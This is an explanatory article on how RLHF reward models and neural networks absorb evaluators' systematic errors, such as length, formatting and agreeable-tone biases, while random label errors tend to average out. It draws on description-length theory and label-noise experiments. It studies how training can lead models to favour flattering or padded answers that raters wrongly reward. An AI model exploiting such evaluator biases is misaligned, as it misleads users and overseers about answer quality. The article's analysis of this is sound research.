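# Systematic and random errors of AI evaluators, and which of them a preference for simplicity learns

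## What are systematic and idiosyncratic errors, and what is a simplicity prior?

Developers train modern AI models partly on judgments of the models' own output. An evaluator, which may be a person, another language model or an automatic checker, judges what a model has produced, and training then makes well-judged output more likely. Some of the evaluator's mistakes are slips, such as clicking the wrong button, while others follow a rule, such as preferring the longer of two answers regardless of content. Statisticians call the first kind random errors and the second kind systematic errors. The difference matters because a model that learns from many thousands of verdicts may learn the rule behind systematic errors, along with whatever it learns about good answers.

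### From judgments to a trained model

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and the environment returns a numerical reward, such as the score in a game. Many goals have no such number, so *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) instead used a human overseer, who said which of two short stretches of the program's behaviour was better. This approach, now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard way to train chatbots.

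Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as a pipeline of three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between answers to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model, called the policy at this stage, so that its answers score higher. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

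The middle step uses labels. Each label records one judgment, usually as a prompt, two answers and a mark showing which answer the rater preferred. Lambert gives the example of a question about sleeping better, with one answer in a single plain sentence and another with headings and numbered tips. If a rater picks the formatted answer, the label records only that choice, not whether the rater chose it for its advice or its layout.

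To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that A beats B is the logistic function of their difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, two points about 88%, and three points about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

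The formula allows for disagreement. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, the fitted gap is about one point, and the other 27 choices are consistent with that gap. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) states the underlying assumption that every pair has a stable probability that A is preferred, that individual labels scatter around it, and that enough labels will recover it. This works if scatter is the only problem with the labels.

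### The regular part and the random part

It helps to write down what goes into one judgment. Take the rater's impression of how much better A is than B, and split it up:

impression = true difference in quality + regular part + random part

The rater chooses A if the sum is positive. The regular part depends on features of the prompt and the answers, so it recurs in new cases with the same features, while the random part is drawn anew each time.

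In an invented example, answer A is better than answer B by 0.5 points, but B is 150 words longer, and raters unknowingly credit each extra word with 0.006 points. B therefore gains 0.9 points for length, which leaves A with a net advantage of 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 before random error. If the random error follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve), the chance of choosing A is exactly what the Bradley–Terry formula gives for that gap, about 40%. Without the length bonus, it would be 62%. Raters disagree in both cases, but the bonus changes which answer the majority chooses, and adding a thousand raters with the same bias would only make the wrong result look more certain. The formula also has only one score per answer, with no separate term for the bonus, so a reward model that fits these choices exactly has to combine quality and length in that score.

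The distinction comes from the science of measurement. The JCGM, the international committee responsible for the standard vocabulary of metrology, defines systematic error as the component of error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements, and random error as the component that varies unpredictably. The two add up to the whole error. The causes of systematic error may be known or unknown.

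Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, apply the distinction to labels. They list ambiguous text, inconsistent human judgment and randomness in a language model's output among the sources of random error. Their examples of systematic error include a model that scores everything higher than people do and one that keeps misclassifying certain topics. They say that random error reduces reliability, while systematic error threatens validity, which is whether the labels measure what they are supposed to measure.

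They also ran a small simulation in which students' performance depended on how specific their goals were, with a true slope of 0.50. Error-free data gave an estimate of 0.49. Adding one unit to every specificity score, a systematic error, left the estimate at 0.49, even though some scores then exceeded the top of the scale. Random error in the same variable lowered the estimate to 0.29. So a systematic error can leave a particular analysis unaffected. A constant shift doesn't affect pairwise labels either. A rater who overrates all answers equally still picks the right one, because the excess cancels in the difference. Systematic errors damage comparisons when they favour one answer over the other.

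For a panel of judges, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, a book they wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, use the picture of a shooting range. Five shooters whose shots cluster below and to the left of the bullseye share an error, which the book calls bias. Five whose shots land all over the target have errors too, but not shared ones, and that is noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to radiation oncology, gives the accompanying equation:

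mean squared error = bias² + noise²

With a bias of 3 and noise of 4, the mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. Averaging sixteen independent judges divides the noise term by sixteen, which reduces the error to 9 + 1 = 10. Adding more judges can't reduce it below 9, the square of the bias.

None of this makes systematic error the larger or the more frequent kind. Raters who press the wrong button three times in ten make a great many errors, some of them gross, and the better answer still collects 70% of the votes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through the opposite case. They suppose that strain makes raters favour emotionally validating answers, that a fifth of labels come from raters in that condition, and that the condition moves the choice by 15 percentage points. The overall preference then moves from 0.50 to 0.53, a score gap of about 0.12 points. Hardly anyone looking at single labels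 would notice. In 10,000 comparisons, though, chance alone moves such a share by about half a percentage point, so a shift of three points would stand out clearly. (The numbers are illustrative: the paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to audit for it, and reports no measured effect.)

Averaging also requires the raters' errors to be independent. In the same paper, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with an assumed correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the random part shrink much more slowly than the number of raters suggests.

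The direction of an evaluator's errors is one clue to whether they are systematic or idiosyncratic. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels and tested whether noise in the labels could explain the mismatches. If it could, the judges' errors should fall on both sides of the labels. On a set of essays by English learners, however, 99.5% of the errors made by one judge, Jev Choice, were below the label. Noise should also cause more mismatches on items where the human raters disagree. But on a test of factuality, Jev Choice matched the label on only 17.4% of the pairs where raters were unanimous, compared with 46.3% of the pairs where they split. There were only 23 unanimous pairs, so the direction of the essay errors is the stronger evidence.

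However, a systematic difference from a label is a systematic error only if the label is right, and the direction of the difference alone doesn't show that. The essay raters had training, and they may have scored learners against other learners, while the automatic judge was given a criterion that mentioned native-like facility.

### Three meanings of "idiosyncratic"

An idiosyncratic error is specific to one label, item or rater and follows no rule that would apply to new cases. People usually call it random error or noise, but it covers three situations that respond differently to attempts to fix them.

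A slip is a mistake that would not recur if the same evaluator judged the same pair again. Sibony and Sunstein call this occasion noise and mention tiredness, bad moods and hurry as causes. Similarly, a language model that samples its verdicts can answer the same question differently on different runs. Asking several times and taking the majority answer is a good remedy, and Fang and colleagues recommend it.

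If an automatic checker's answer key is wrong for problem 812, the checker rejects the correct solution to that problem every time. By the metrologists' definition this error is systematic, because it stays constant when the measurement is repeated. But a learner is affected by whether the error recurs on *new* cases. One wrong entry in the key doesn't affect problem 813, so by this criterion the error is idiosyncratic. If the checker had rejected the solution because it cannot read fractions, the error would follow a rule that also applies to other problems with fractions, and it would be systematic.

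One rater's quirk can be a systematic error or look like random error, depending on who else is rating. Sibony and Sunstein describe a tough judge and a lenient one, whose average sentences differ (level noise), and judges who rank the same ten cases differently because particular offences or defendants strike them differently (pattern noise). In one study the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. The tough judge is consistently tough, but across a large and varied panel, opposite quirks cancel and what remains looks like noise. They do not cancel if the panel is small, or if its members were hired and trained in the same way. When one language model labels an entire dataset, no other raters offset its quirk, which becomes the dataset's systematic error.

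Some disagreement between raters isn't error. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes among a rater's stable responses to an item, mistakes in recording them, and the effect of forcing a single choice. Two careful people can read an ambiguous instruction differently and each be right about their own reading. Treating the minority vote as a mistake would then discard information.

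The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses "idiosyncratic biases" to mean biases towards features peculiar to text written by language models: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. All five recur across prompts and follow easily stated rules, so they are systematic errors in the terms used above. "Noise" is also used in different ways. In Kahneman's book it includes a single judge's consistent severity, while Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write of "systematic" label noise, which would count as bias in the terms used here.

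The same cause can produce both systematic and idiosyncratic errors. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where the public compares chatbots, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully, or may judge them by length, tone or formatting. Hurried users add random noise if they pick an answer at random, but they add a systematic bias if they pick the longer one.

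### Simplicity and description length

In statistics, a prior is the weight a learner gives to each possible explanation before seeing any data. A simplicity prior, which is a formal version of Occam's razor, gives more weight to explanations with shorter descriptions, so when several fit the data equally well, the learner favors the shortest.

A sequence of zeros and ones has a short description if a program much shorter than the sequence can print it. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this with sequences of 10,000 digits. One is "0001" repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print with a loop. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin. Almost certainly, no program that prints it is much shorter than the sequence itself, because the program has to list the tosses.

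Grünwald also gives a sequence with about four 0s for every 1, in no particular order. No short program prints it exactly, but knowing that 0s are four times as common allows a more compact code, just as Morse code gives the most common letters the shortest signals. Biased labels look more like this sequence than like the repeated 0001, because an evaluator that prefers longer answers will choose them more often, but not every time.

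Real data contain both patterns and random variation, so description length counts the bits needed to state a rule plus the bits needed to state the data once the rule is known. The second part covers whatever the rule gets wrong. Grünwald gives the example of fitting a curve to points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to state but may miss a real bend in the data, which leaves many deviations to record. A curve with enough terms can pass through every point exactly, but it takes many bits to state and usually predicts new points badly. The total is smallest for a curve between these extremes. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) presents minimizing this total as automatic protection against overfitting, which means treating random fluctuations as part of the trend.

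No program can find the shortest description of every dataset, so actual learners can at best approximate this ideal. The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. Grünwald explains that switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the shortest length by no more than a fixed constant, which is negligible for long data but can determine the outcome for small samples. Nobody has written down the description language for a neural network, so calling a rule "simple" for a network is partly a guess.

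With labels, the rule might be "raters choose the more accurate answer, with a bonus for length", and the exceptions would be the misclicks. The bonus takes a few words to state and applies to every pair, while each misclick needs its own entry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in 2022 that human raters' errors can be described compactly in this way. Because biases take less description to fit than random errors, a simplicity prior might learn the biases and leave out the random errors.

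## Why would a simplicity prior keep regular errors and drop random ones?

Yudkowsky's argument is about length, so it can be checked by counting bits, usually under the minimum description length (MDL) principle. In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, Rissanen (1978) observed that the number of digits needed to write down a series of measurements depends on the model assumed, and proposed choosing the model that makes the total description shortest. A rule is therefore worth adding when it saves more bits on the data than it takes to state.

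### Paying for a rule in bits

*Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Quinlan and Rivest, 1989) presents this as a game between a sender and a receiver. Both have a table of the outlook, temperature, humidity and wind on 14 Saturday mornings. Only the sender has the last column, which records whether each morning suited some unnamed activity, and wants to transmit it in as few bits as possible. Sending the column directly takes 14 bits, one for each yes or no. The sender can instead transmit a rule that predicts the column from the weather, followed by a list of the mornings on which the rule fails. This takes fewer bits if the rule is short and seldom fails.

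The same game works for preference labels. Both players have every prompt and both answers, but the receiver is missing the column that records which answer the rater chose, so the message only has to encode those choices.

Exceptions have a price too. To say which k of n cases are exceptions, Quinlan and Rivest first send the number k and then pick out one of the possible sets of k cases, which costs

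log₂(b + 1) + log₂ C(n, k) bits,

where b is the largest number of exceptions that could occur and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. In their table nine of the fourteen mornings are suitable, and listing those nine this way takes 14.9 bits, slightly more than sending the column directly. The method saves a lot only when exceptions are rare.

For long tables there is a more convenient calculation. Grünwald shows that if a rule gives a label the probability p, the natural cost of that label is −log₂ p bits. Take a rule that is right 95% of the time and says so. Each label it predicts correctly costs 0.07 bits, each surprise costs 4.3 bits, and the average is 0.286. With no rule at all, a choice between two answers costs a full bit. The saving per label is therefore

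1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and a rule pays for itself once the number of labels exceeds its own length divided by this saving. (The two-part sum is the most direct form of MDL but not the most economical: *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that other codes generally do better. The break-even points below are specific to the two-part sum.)

The link between bits and probabilities also explains why a preference for short descriptions counts as a prior. A rule of L bits has a prior probability of about 2^−L, so a 20-bit rule starts at roughly one in a million. Each bit the rule saves in describing the labels doubles the evidence for it, so 20 bits of savings offset the low prior. Grünwald warns against reading this as a belief that simple rules are more likely to be true. He calls it a strategy for learning from small samples, which can work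 well even when the world is complicated. This matters here because the shortest good description of a rater's choices need not describe which answers are good.

### Five hundred errors, with and without a pattern

Suppose a learner has 10,000 labels and already knows the rule the evaluator uses to judge, but 5% of the labels, chosen at random, are flipped. Given the rule, recording the labels takes 0.286 bits each, or about 2,860 bits in total. The learner could instead add a list of the 500 flips to the rule, which would then reproduce every label. But specifying which 500 labels were flipped also takes about 2,860 bits, so this only moves the bits from the data to the rule without reducing the total.

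A cleverer way of listing the 500 flipped labels would not help. Grünwald argues that there are few short descriptions, so hardly any random sequences can have one. If someone fixes a coding scheme before seeing the results of fair coin tosses, the chance that it shortens them by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. The same counting argument applies to the positions of the flips. Listing each flipped label by its number is less efficient, taking 13.3 bits per label, or about 6,600 bits in all. No list of past flips helps to predict label 10,001.

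The same 500 errors could instead follow a rule. For example, they might all occur on requests for a summary where one answer uses bullet points, with the evaluator always picking that answer even though the other is better. Stating this rule might take 100 bits, but it removes all 2,860 bits of exceptions, so the description becomes about 2,760 bits shorter. Exceptions take an average of 0.286 bits per label, so the rule starts to shorten the description after about 350 labels, when the evaluator has made only 17 or 18 of these mistakes. The rule also applies to label 10,001 if that label is for a summary request where one answer uses bullet points.

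Both cases have the same number of errors, and a learner that ignores the errors needs the same number of extra bits to encode the data. The only difference is that regular errors have a description shorter than a list of them.

This reasoning assumes that the learner may leave some labels unexplained. In *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, Manoj and Srebro (2023) study a learner that must choose the shortest program that reproduces every training label. They prove that the good rule can be combined with a scrambling function that happens to reverse its predictions on exactly the 500 exceptional items, and that this program is shorter than the rule plus a list of those items. Selecting the function takes about 2,860 bits, while the list takes more because it must store enough of each item to recognise it. The list would do little harm on new items, but the function reverses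 about 5% of the predictions on them, at random.

If a fraction L of the labels is flipped, this learner's error on new labels with the same noise tends to 2L(1 − L). With 5% flipped, that is 9.5%, compared with 5% for the good rule alone. So even a strong preference for short programs doesn't filter out noise when the learner must fit every label. But the errors it learns are scattered and don't favour any particular sort of answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether neural networks behave like this learner or ignore the flipped labels.

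### A cheap bias and an expensive truth

In that example, the learner already had the evaluator's real standard, so the standard added no bits to what it had to encode. Usually the learner has to learn both the standard and the bias from the same labels, and the standard may take far more bits to state than the bias.

The following numbers are invented. A rule "the longer answer wins" costs 20 bits: ten to pick length out of a thousand candidate features, and ten for the direction and strength of the preference. It agrees with 60% of the labels. A rule "the better answer wins" costs 10,000 bits, because it has to spell out what makes an answer good, and it agrees with 75%. (At eight bits per character, 10,000 bits is about 200 words of English, which is surely too little to define a good answer from scratch.)

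The length rule saves 1 − H(0.60) = 0.029 bits per label, and after about 690 comparisons it has saved as many bits as it takes to describe. The quality rule saves 0.189 bits per label, more than six times as much, but it takes 10,000 bits to describe, so it needs about 53,000 comparisons to reach the same point. Between 690 and 53,000 comparisons, a learner that minimises description length learns the length rule but not the quality rule. With a few thousand labels, "longer wins" is the shorter description of what the raters did, so the learner hasn't misread the data.

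One might hope that quality would drive out length once it became affordable. If the learner could hold only one rule, that would happen at about 62,500 comparisons. But a learner can hold both, and then it keeps both. Suppose that the better answer is the longer one in half of the pairs. The two rates of agreement then fit raters who choose the better answer 85% of the time when it is also longer, and 65% of the time when it is shorter. A rule with both clauses predicts these two rates and saves 0.228 bits per label. Length still contributes 0.039 of those bits, which is more than it saved on its own. The totals, rounded to the nearest ten bits, are:

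| What the learner states | 1,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Longer wins | 990 | 9,730 | 97,120 |
| Better wins | 10,810 | 18,110 | 91,130 |
| Both | 10,790 | 17,740 | 87,220 |

The length rule gives the shortest description at 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, and the combined rule does at 100,000, so quality alone doesn't give the shortest description at any of these sizes.

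These results depend on how many bits it takes to describe quality, which depends on what the learner already knows. A language model trained on a lot of text may already have some concept of a good answer, so the labels only need to identify it. If that takes 50 bits, the rule "better wins" saves more bits than it takes to describe after about 265 comparisons, and the length bonus does so after about 510. The learner now picks up quality before the length bonus, but it still learns both.

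In the theory, prior knowledge changes the language in which the learner writes its rules. Switching between general-purpose languages changes a rule's length by at most a fixed constant, and *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that such a bound also holds for two-part codes. But the two rules in this example differ by only 9,980 bits, and a constant of that size could make either one the shorter. Whether a bias is "simple" and quality "complex" therefore depends on the learner, and the argument is weaker for a learner that already has good concepts.

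*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of accounting on neural networks that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. Each image contained three clues. The digit's shape determined the label. Its colour was easier to use but only correlated with the label. A watermark, which was a strip of pixels drawn from a bank of random patterns, predicted the label very well, but only for a network that had memorised the patterns.

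The researchers first measured how many bits it took to learn each clue. They trained networks on images in which they had shuffled everything else, and added up the extra bits a network needed to predict the labels before it had mastered the clue. From these totals they calculated the dataset size at which a network should switch from one clue to another. Then they trained new networks on datasets of many sizes and shuffled one clue at a time in the test images. They treated the clue whose shuffling reduced accuracy most as the one the network relied on.

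With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more data they relied on shape. In a second set-up they relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and on the watermark at larger ones. The networks switched to shape with less data when colour was less reliable, and they needed more data to switch to the watermark when its bank contained more patterns. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The theory predicts sudden switches, but the observed ones were gradual, which Marty and colleagues attribute to networks using two clues at once.

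This is good evidence, at least on a small image task, that what networks learn depends on how much complexity a pattern adds once and how much it improves the prediction of each label. Part of the agreement comes from the measure of simplicity, which counts a clue as simple if a network learns it quickly. Colour also had no influence on the label, so a network that could read the shape had less use for colour. By contrast, a biased evaluator's preference for length does influence the labels, so a learner that has mastered quality can still predict them better by retaining that preference.

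### More labels, less noise, subtler biases

More comparisons average out more of the noise. When a learner estimates how often the longer answer wins, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 comparisons and about 0.15 with 100,000.

More labels also let the learner pick up weaker biases. When a rule agrees with close to half of the labels, the bits it saves per label are roughly 2.9 times the square of the difference between its agreement rate and one half. A bias ten times weaker therefore needs a hundred times as many labels. A 20-bit rule has to agree with about 52.6% of the labels to be worth stating at 10,000 comparisons, but only 50.3% at a million. Marty and colleagues found a related effect with the watermark in their experiment, a clue that took many bits to describe. More data led the networks away from the robust clue and towards the watermark, which would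 fail elsewhere. They conclude that limiting the data can act as regularisation, a restraint on the complexity of the rule the learner adopts.

Stating a rule takes a fixed number of bits, while the bits it saves grow with every label, so with unlimited data any rule that improves prediction at all will eventually save more bits than it takes to state. Grünwald reports a corresponding theorem that, for a wide variety of models, any fixed code for the rules, however arbitrary, leads two-part MDL to the source that generated the data, as long as that source is among the candidates and has a finite description.

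In the example the source is the raters' behaviour, so the learner ends up predicting 85% and 65%, which include the length bonus. A learner with a different prior ends up with the same predictions. So does a learner with no preference for simplicity, if it is consistent, meaning that it finds the true source given enough data. Any learner that can represent the bias and has enough labels will reproduce it, so it would be wrong to blame the simplicity prior for biased predictions, as one version of Yudkowsky's argument does. The prior determines which rules are learned first and how much data each one needs. This can matter a great deal because labels are limited, and a learner that stops at 10,000 comparisons has learned only the bias.

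The theorem also has conditions, one of which concerns systematic errors. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) analyses a learner that chooses among yes-or-no rules and penalises mistakes as if they had no pattern. This learner is guaranteed to find the best rule eventually if the mistakes are random flips, equally likely for every input, but not if they depend on the input, as systematic errors do. When some short rule is wrong on 5% of the labels, the learner may then settle permanently on a rule that is wrong on up to 18%.

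The proof uses an unlimited supply of mediocre features, each of which matches the label more often than not. Given enough of them, one will match every label in the sample by coincidence, and naming that feature takes fewer bits than listing the exceptions to the good rule. With more labels, such a coincidence becomes less likely for any one feature, but the list of exceptions also grows, so more data never corrects the wrong choice. Zhu and Srebro designed this as a worst case, so it doesn't provide an estimate of how ordinary learners behave. It also doesn't offer a way around the bias, because a learner that fails like this predicts the labels badly without judging quality any better. Still, it shows that the claim that a learner with unlimited data will learn to predict the labels as given holds only if the learner can express how the errors depend on the input.

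### Systematic errors that a simplicity prior leaves out

A learner with a simplicity prior picks up regular errors only if the rule behind them shortens the description of the available labels by more than the length of the rule itself. Quinlan and Rivest make this point about decision trees, where a dependency that is weak or appears in only a few cases does not justify another branch.

A learner needed 690 comparisons to pick up the length bias, which agreed with 60% of the labels. It would need about 69,000 if the bias agreed with only 51%, if it kept its strength but applied to only one pair in a hundred, or if it applied to every pair but took 2,000 bits to state. With 10,000 comparisons, the learner would treat all three biases as noise, although each is systematic.

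A developer could try to exploit this by making the prior stronger. Zhu and Srebro strengthen it by multiplying the bits of every rule by a weight. With a weight of ten, the length rule in the example saves more bits than it adds only after 6,900 comparisons, so a learner with 5,000 comparisons leaves it out. The quality rule then needs about 530,000. Because the weight applies equally to every rule, a stronger prior can keep a bias out and let quality in only if quality needs fewer comparisons than the bias. This is possible when pretraining has left the quality rule needing few extra bits and the bias is long, weak or rare, but not when the bias is "longer wins" and quality has to be learned from nothing. Zhu and Srebro also find that the weight can be too large. A weight that grows with the square root of the number of labels restores the guarantee that the learner finds the best rule,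 but one that grows in proportion to that number can leave the learner no better than guessing, however many labels it gets.

A learner that leaves out a long rule may still pick up some of its effects. Raters might favour a confident tone on medical and legal questions, except where the prompt asks for caution, and less so when the answer cites sources. The full rule may be too complex to learn, but "favour confident answers" is simple and captures part of it. In one of Grünwald's examples, a learner that can only use polynomials approximates an exponential curve, with a simple polynomial at first and more complex ones as data accumulates. A complicated bias could be learned in the same way, as a crude version that becomes more exact with more labels. The crude version would also introduce a new error by favouring confident answers where the raters never did.

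The remaining mistakes are stable but have no pattern, like the wrong entry for problem 812 in a checker's answer key. If the checker has 10,000 problems, naming one of them takes 13.3 bits. Suppose that 5% of its verdicts are wrong overall, so the learner needs 4.3 bits to encode an unexpected verdict. If problem 812 comes up once, noting the exception takes more bits than it saves, and the learner does best to treat the verdict as noise. If the checker grades many correct attempts at problem 812 and rejects them all, the note saves 4.3 bits per rejection, and by the fourth it has saved more bits than it takes. The learner then has a reason to memorise the mistake, as it would with a systematic error. But it would need a separate note for each wrong entry, even if there were 500 of them.

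Whether such mistakes lack a pattern can also depend on what the learner can describe. In MDL, noise is whatever must still be recorded once the model is given, and Grünwald stresses that we can never rule out that another model would compress the same data well. The 500 wrong entries may all come from one careless contributor. If the data show who wrote each problem, a rule a few dozen bits long replaces the whole list and also applies to every problem that contributor writes next.

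## Do neural networks ignore random label errors in practice?

The calculations so far describe an ideal learner that looks for the shortest description of its labels. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which changes a network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) in many small steps that make the training labels more probable. Gradient descent does not explicitly look for a short description. Whether a network trained this way behaves like the ideal learner depends on whether it favours simple functions and what it does with labels that no simple function fits.

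### Evidence for a simplicity prior

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested which functions a network favours before it sees any data by repeatedly setting its parameters at random and recording the function it computed. They used a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can take 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them. Some functions came up again and again, although billions of draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice if all functions were equally likely.

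The frequent functions were all simple. To measure this, the researchers wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and estimated how far the string could be compressed. The results agreed with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the estimated complexity of the function, and a and b are constants that don't depend on the function. Apart from the constants, this is the 2^−L of a description-length prior. It is only an upper limit, so complex functions can't be common, but some simple functions may also be rare.

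A network might have this bias but succeed for another reason. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) varied the strength of the bias in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* In networks with the tanh activation function, drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks fit every training label, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs. The strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

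Even the weakly biased networks gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. But the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the complex functions were more probable in total than the simple ones, although each was very improbable. In the strongly biased networks, the probability of each function fell with complexity roughly as fast as the number of functions grew. A preference for simplicity can therefore be this strong and still not prevent overfitting.

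The strongly biased networks also tended to learn a function simpler than the target. This fits the earlier suggestion that a learner first picks up a crude version of a complicated bias.

These networks are tiny, but Valle Pérez and colleagues found the same relation between probability and simplicity in an image network labelling 1,000 photographs. In the coloured-digit experiment described above, which used trained networks, description length predicted which clue a network would use.

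### The objection from fixed circuits

Critics object that theorems about short programs don't apply to neural networks, because gradient descent never searches over programs of different lengths. A network has the same wiring, number of parameters and running time whatever it has learned.

*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, by Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, discusses a reply based on programs of equal length. Suppose every program is 100 bits long. If a function needs only 20 of those bits, the other 80 can take any value, so 2^80 programs compute it. Only 2^40 programs compute a function that needs 60 bits. A program chosen at random is then about a trillion times more likely to compute the simpler function, even though all the programs are equally long. Likewise, many more of a network's parameter settings produce a simple function than a complex one, as the random-parameter experiments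 found.

Another reply is that a large network can contain a small circuit. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to a running result. He defines a weighted sum of the sizes of the parameters and proves that when this sum is small, most of the connections can be removed with little change in the output, leaving a small circuit. Conversely, a small circuit can be turned into a network with a low sum. However, minimising the sum only guarantees a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest possible size, so if 1,000 gates are enough, the guarantee allows about a million.

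*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a tighter relation for networks that run the same layers in a loop and store each weight to a fixed precision. For complex functions, the smallest total weight such a network needs to compute a function is proportional to K / log₂ K, where K is the length of the shortest program for that function. Developers commonly train networks with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. In these looped networks, weight decay amounts to a penalty on program length.

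Both theorems concern the best network that exists, which gradient descent may not find, so the objection keeps some force. Musat also reports that the result does not easily extend to random weights. As looped networks with independently drawn weights get larger, either almost none of them have a small total weight or almost none ever produce any output.

In a discussion with Lucius, who agrees with much of their argument, Kaarel and Dmitry argue that gradient descent changes a network only slightly at each step, so it can learn a function only if a path of gradual improvements leads there. Their example is parity, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of inputs in some unknown subset are switched on. The rule is short and a little algebra would find the subset, but networks struggle to learn it. If a rater's errors followed such a rule, they would be systematic and have a short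 description, but a network would probably still treat them as noise.

Mingard and colleagues provide some evidence in the other direction. They predicted which functions trained networks would reach by combining the bias of random networks with how well functions of each complexity fit the data, and the prediction captured the main trends. So in small networks, at least, gradient descent seems to find mostly the functions that random sampling would find. The two could still differ on harder problems.

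A different criticism concerns the word "simple". *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that classical learning theory proves that a learner restricted to a *class* of models with little flexibility will probably do about as well on new data as on its training data. Newer explanations of deep learning refer instead to the simplicity of the one model that training selects. No comparable theorem links a single model's simplicity to its accuracy on new data, and how simple a model is depends on the language used to describe it.

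This weakens the claim that networks generalise well *because* they choose simple models. It does less to weaken a prediction about which errors a network will copy, since that prediction doesn't depend on simple rules being true. But only experiments can settle which biases are simple for a network.

### Networks can memorise random labels

A preference for simplicity does not prevent neural networks from fitting noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones. Standard networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but were useless on new images, because there was no pattern to learn. The same networks, given the original labels, fitted those too and did well on new images. According to Valle Pérez and colleagues, memorising the random labels did not take much longer than ordinary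 training.

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with and without three common methods for limiting memorisation: altering the images slightly during training, weight decay, and dropout, which disables random parts of the network at each step. Networks trained on the real labels still did well on new images without any of these methods, and in most cases networks could still fit the random labels closely when the methods were used. So neither the network's own bias nor these methods reliably stop it from memorising.

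Like the shortest-program learner described earlier, a network that fits every noisy label gets a perfect score on the training labels, so you can't tell from that score that some of the labels are wrong.

But wholly random labels are an extreme case. An evaluator's labels usually contain a pattern as well as noise, and a network that can memorise the noise may still learn the pattern.

### A hundred random labels for every clean one

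*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) tested this by keeping a fixed set of correctly labelled images, adding more and more copies with random labels, and measuring accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

| Image collection | Random labels per clean label | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | over 90% |
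| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 10 | over 85% |
| ImageNet (photographs, many classes) | 5 | over 70% (right class among the top five guesses) |

Counting the labels helps explain the MNIST result. Of every 101 labels, one is certainly right and about 10 of the random ones are right by chance, so the correct digit gets about 11 labels and each wrong digit about 10. Chance alone moves each count by about three, so a lead of one label is too small to reliably identify the digit in a single image. But MNIST has roughly 6,000 training images of each digit. Over all the threes, the label "3" appears about 66,000 times and each wrong label about 60,000 times, while chance moves these counts by only a few hundred. A network can therefore find the right answer easily, but only if it treats all threes alike instead of treating every image separately.

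The design made memorising harder than usual, because the same image appeared many times with contradictory labels and no function of the image could fit them all. Rolnick and colleagues checked whether this mattered by training on 2,500 clean MNIST images and taking the noisy examples from the rest of the collection without repeats. The results were essentially the same. However, that check can't have reached the most extreme noise levels, because the remaining 57,500 images provide only 23 noisy examples per clean one.

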